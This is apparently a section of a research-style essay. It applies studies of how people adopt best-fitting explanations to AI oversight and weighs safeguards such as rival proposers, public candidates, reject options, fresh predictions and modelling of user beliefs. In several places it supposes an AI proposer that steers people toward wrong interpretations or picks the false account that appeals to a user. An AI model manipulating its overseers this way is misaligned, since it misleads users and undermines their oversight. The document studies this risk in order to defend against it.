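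The advisers adjusted their stories to fit the record, for example by moving the change of chief executive to an earlier year so that the new one got credit for more successes. Better-fitting stories changed investors' beliefs more, even when investors knew that the adviser had no extra information. When investors had to choose between an adviser's story and the process that had produced the record, they picked the adviser's story 49% of the time, about as often as if they had chosen at random.

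People may also favour the best-fitting account when nobody is trying to persuade them. In *Weighting Competing Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2026), participants saw a signal that could have come from either of two processes, along with the prediction each process implied. The correct approach is to average the two predictions, weighting each by how probable its process is given the signal. Only 8% of answers matched this average, while a third put all the weight on the better-fitting process. Relying on that process alone remained the most common approach even when the researchers displayed the correct average as a third option.

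In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, Qiao (2026) found that most participants were more careful. Of 193 students, more than 60% behaved as though they averaged across the accounts, and about 17% as though they picked the best-fitting one. Qiao did not show participants what each account predicted, which may explain part of the difference between the studies, since ready-made predictions may make it easier to adopt one account wholesale. The studies also classified participants differently, and an alternative analysis of Qiao's data put about a third of the students in the best-fit group.

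Qiao also tested whether a stake in the answer changes what people believe. A ball came from one of two urns, X or Y, and in half of the rounds participants earned about 13 cents more if the urn was X. The bonus should not affect anyone's estimate, but it raised the reported probability of X by 8.4 percentage points among people who picked the best-fitting account, compared with 0.5 points among those who averaged.

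Qiao's theory explains how a small preference can have a large effect. In one problem, the better-fitting account gives X a probability of 29% and its rival gives 74%. Suppose wishful thinking multiplies the weight of evidence for X by some factor. At a factor of 1.7, someone who picks the best-fitting account still picks the first one and reports 41%. At 1.8, the rival seems to fit better, so they switch to it and report 83%. Someone who averages the two accounts would report 63% at that factor, up from 49% without wishful thinking. Like belief bias, this effect could lead people towards the interpretation they would prefer to be true, even if the proposer is honest.

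### Rival proposers

One safeguard is to let a second system challenge the first. Barron and Fries found that advisers made less biased claims when they had to compete with a better-fitting story, but three other measures meant to protect investors did not bring the average investor closer to the truth.

In theory, competition between persuaders can prevent receivers from learning. If two persuaders want opposite conclusions and receivers are open to any account, each persuader can undercut the other with a story that fits the evidence better. The winning story presents past outcomes as inevitable, so they give receivers no reason to change their beliefs. In the coin case, receivers would forecast a 50% chance of heads despite the evidence for 57%. This is safer than forecasting 80%, but it makes no use of the system's information.

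A rival that wants receivers to reach the right conclusion does better if it isn't limited to true accounts. When receivers were open to any account, a persuader competing against the true account of the five results could raise the forecast to 99%, but only to 76% against a well-meaning rival that was free to propose a false account that fit better. Schwartzstein and Sunderam found that such an account could lead to the correct forecast while fitting 29 times better than the true one. This is awkward for AI oversight because few developers would want to train a system to protect people with false explanations.

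A simpler restriction is to show the same candidates to everyone. People with different beliefs find different stories convincing, so a persuader who can tailor messages in private has an advantage. In one of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, a broker can persuade an optimist and a pessimist separately, but no single public message persuades both. A chatbot has this advantage because it talks to each user privately.

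### Rejecting every candidate

A "none of these" option lets people keep their own account, which corresponds to the default in the theory. This option protects them best when their account already explains the data well. For example, nobody could persuade an experienced driver that a red light means "go".

The option is less useful when the data are noisy. In the coin case, the receiver's own account was true, but they gave it up because the swap story fitted better. The option also makes little difference to someone who had no explanation before seeing the candidates. APEL's reject option can reveal that the right query is missing, but a proposer that steers the choice would try to make a wrong candidate look satisfactory.

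### Predictions on new data

A proposer can fit an account to results it has already seen, but not to results that don't exist yet. People could derive predictions from each candidate, wait, and compare them with the results. If the coin lands heads 12 times in the next 20 tosses, the true account fits those 20 tosses alone about twice as well as the swap story does. Over all 25 tosses, the swap story still fits 2.4 times better, so people need to score the new results separately. But the swap story's forecast has fallen from 80% to 64%, so believing it does less harm.

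Schwartzstein and Sunderam discuss the business book *Good to Great* (2001), for which Jim Collins selected 11 companies whose shares had done exceptionally well for 15 years and looked for what they had in common. At the time, the data were eight times more likely if the companies had changed than if they had been lucky. Over nearly 20 further years, their shares did slightly worse than average, which made the whole record 25% less likely under the book's account than under luck. But the book was still among the five best-selling business books in 2016–2017. New data help only if the people choosing look at them and the proposer cannot revise its story unnoticed.

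Making the proposer commit to its interpretations before it sees any data is not enough either. Aina's *Tailored Stories* shows that a persuader who doesn't know what the receiver will observe can still steer them by supplying several interpretations in advance. For instance, an adviser could tell an investor that a rising price shows momentum and that a falling price means a recovery is due. An investor who adopts whichever account best fits the price movement may become more optimistic in both cases. In Aina and Schneider's experiment, half of the pairs of answers moved in the same direction whatever the signal was.

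The new data also have to distinguish between the candidate interpretations, as a trip to New York would distinguish between readings of "keep my mornings free". Sometimes the cases that matter are too rare, too distant or too dangerous to wait for.

### Modelling what the chooser believes

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) suggest correcting for the chooser's misunderstandings instead of preventing them. Suppose a user approves a plan because they think a call will end at ten, but it will last until noon. A system that knows what the user believed learns that they like short calls, instead of concluding from the approval that they like long ones.

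The same correction could apply to a choice between interpretations. If a user picks "no meetings before noon in your home time zone", believing it will protect their mornings in New York, the system should learn from that intention as well as the wording.

Lang and Forré analyse when such a model of human beliefs is enough to determine what people value and when ambiguity remains. The model need not be exact if it is flexible enough to cover the beliefs people really have. They suggest looking for those beliefs in the internal representations of large AI models, but call this proposal preliminary. It also faces the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified, that nobody can tell from behaviour alone whether a person made a mistake or wanted the result. A proposer with exact information about what a user misunderstood could choose the false account most likely to appeal to them, so developers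 would have to keep this information from the proposer.

### Could a model choose instead?

If people are easy to mislead, another AI system could choose for them, but its choices could differ from a person's. When Zhang, Wang and Su had a language model pick features that control personality traits, psychologists rejected nearly two thirds of its choices.

A model might choose better between readings of an ordinary request, especially if it had detailed information about the user. But if the system is meant to learn the user's own preference, another model can only estimate that preference, and two models with similar training may make the same mistake.
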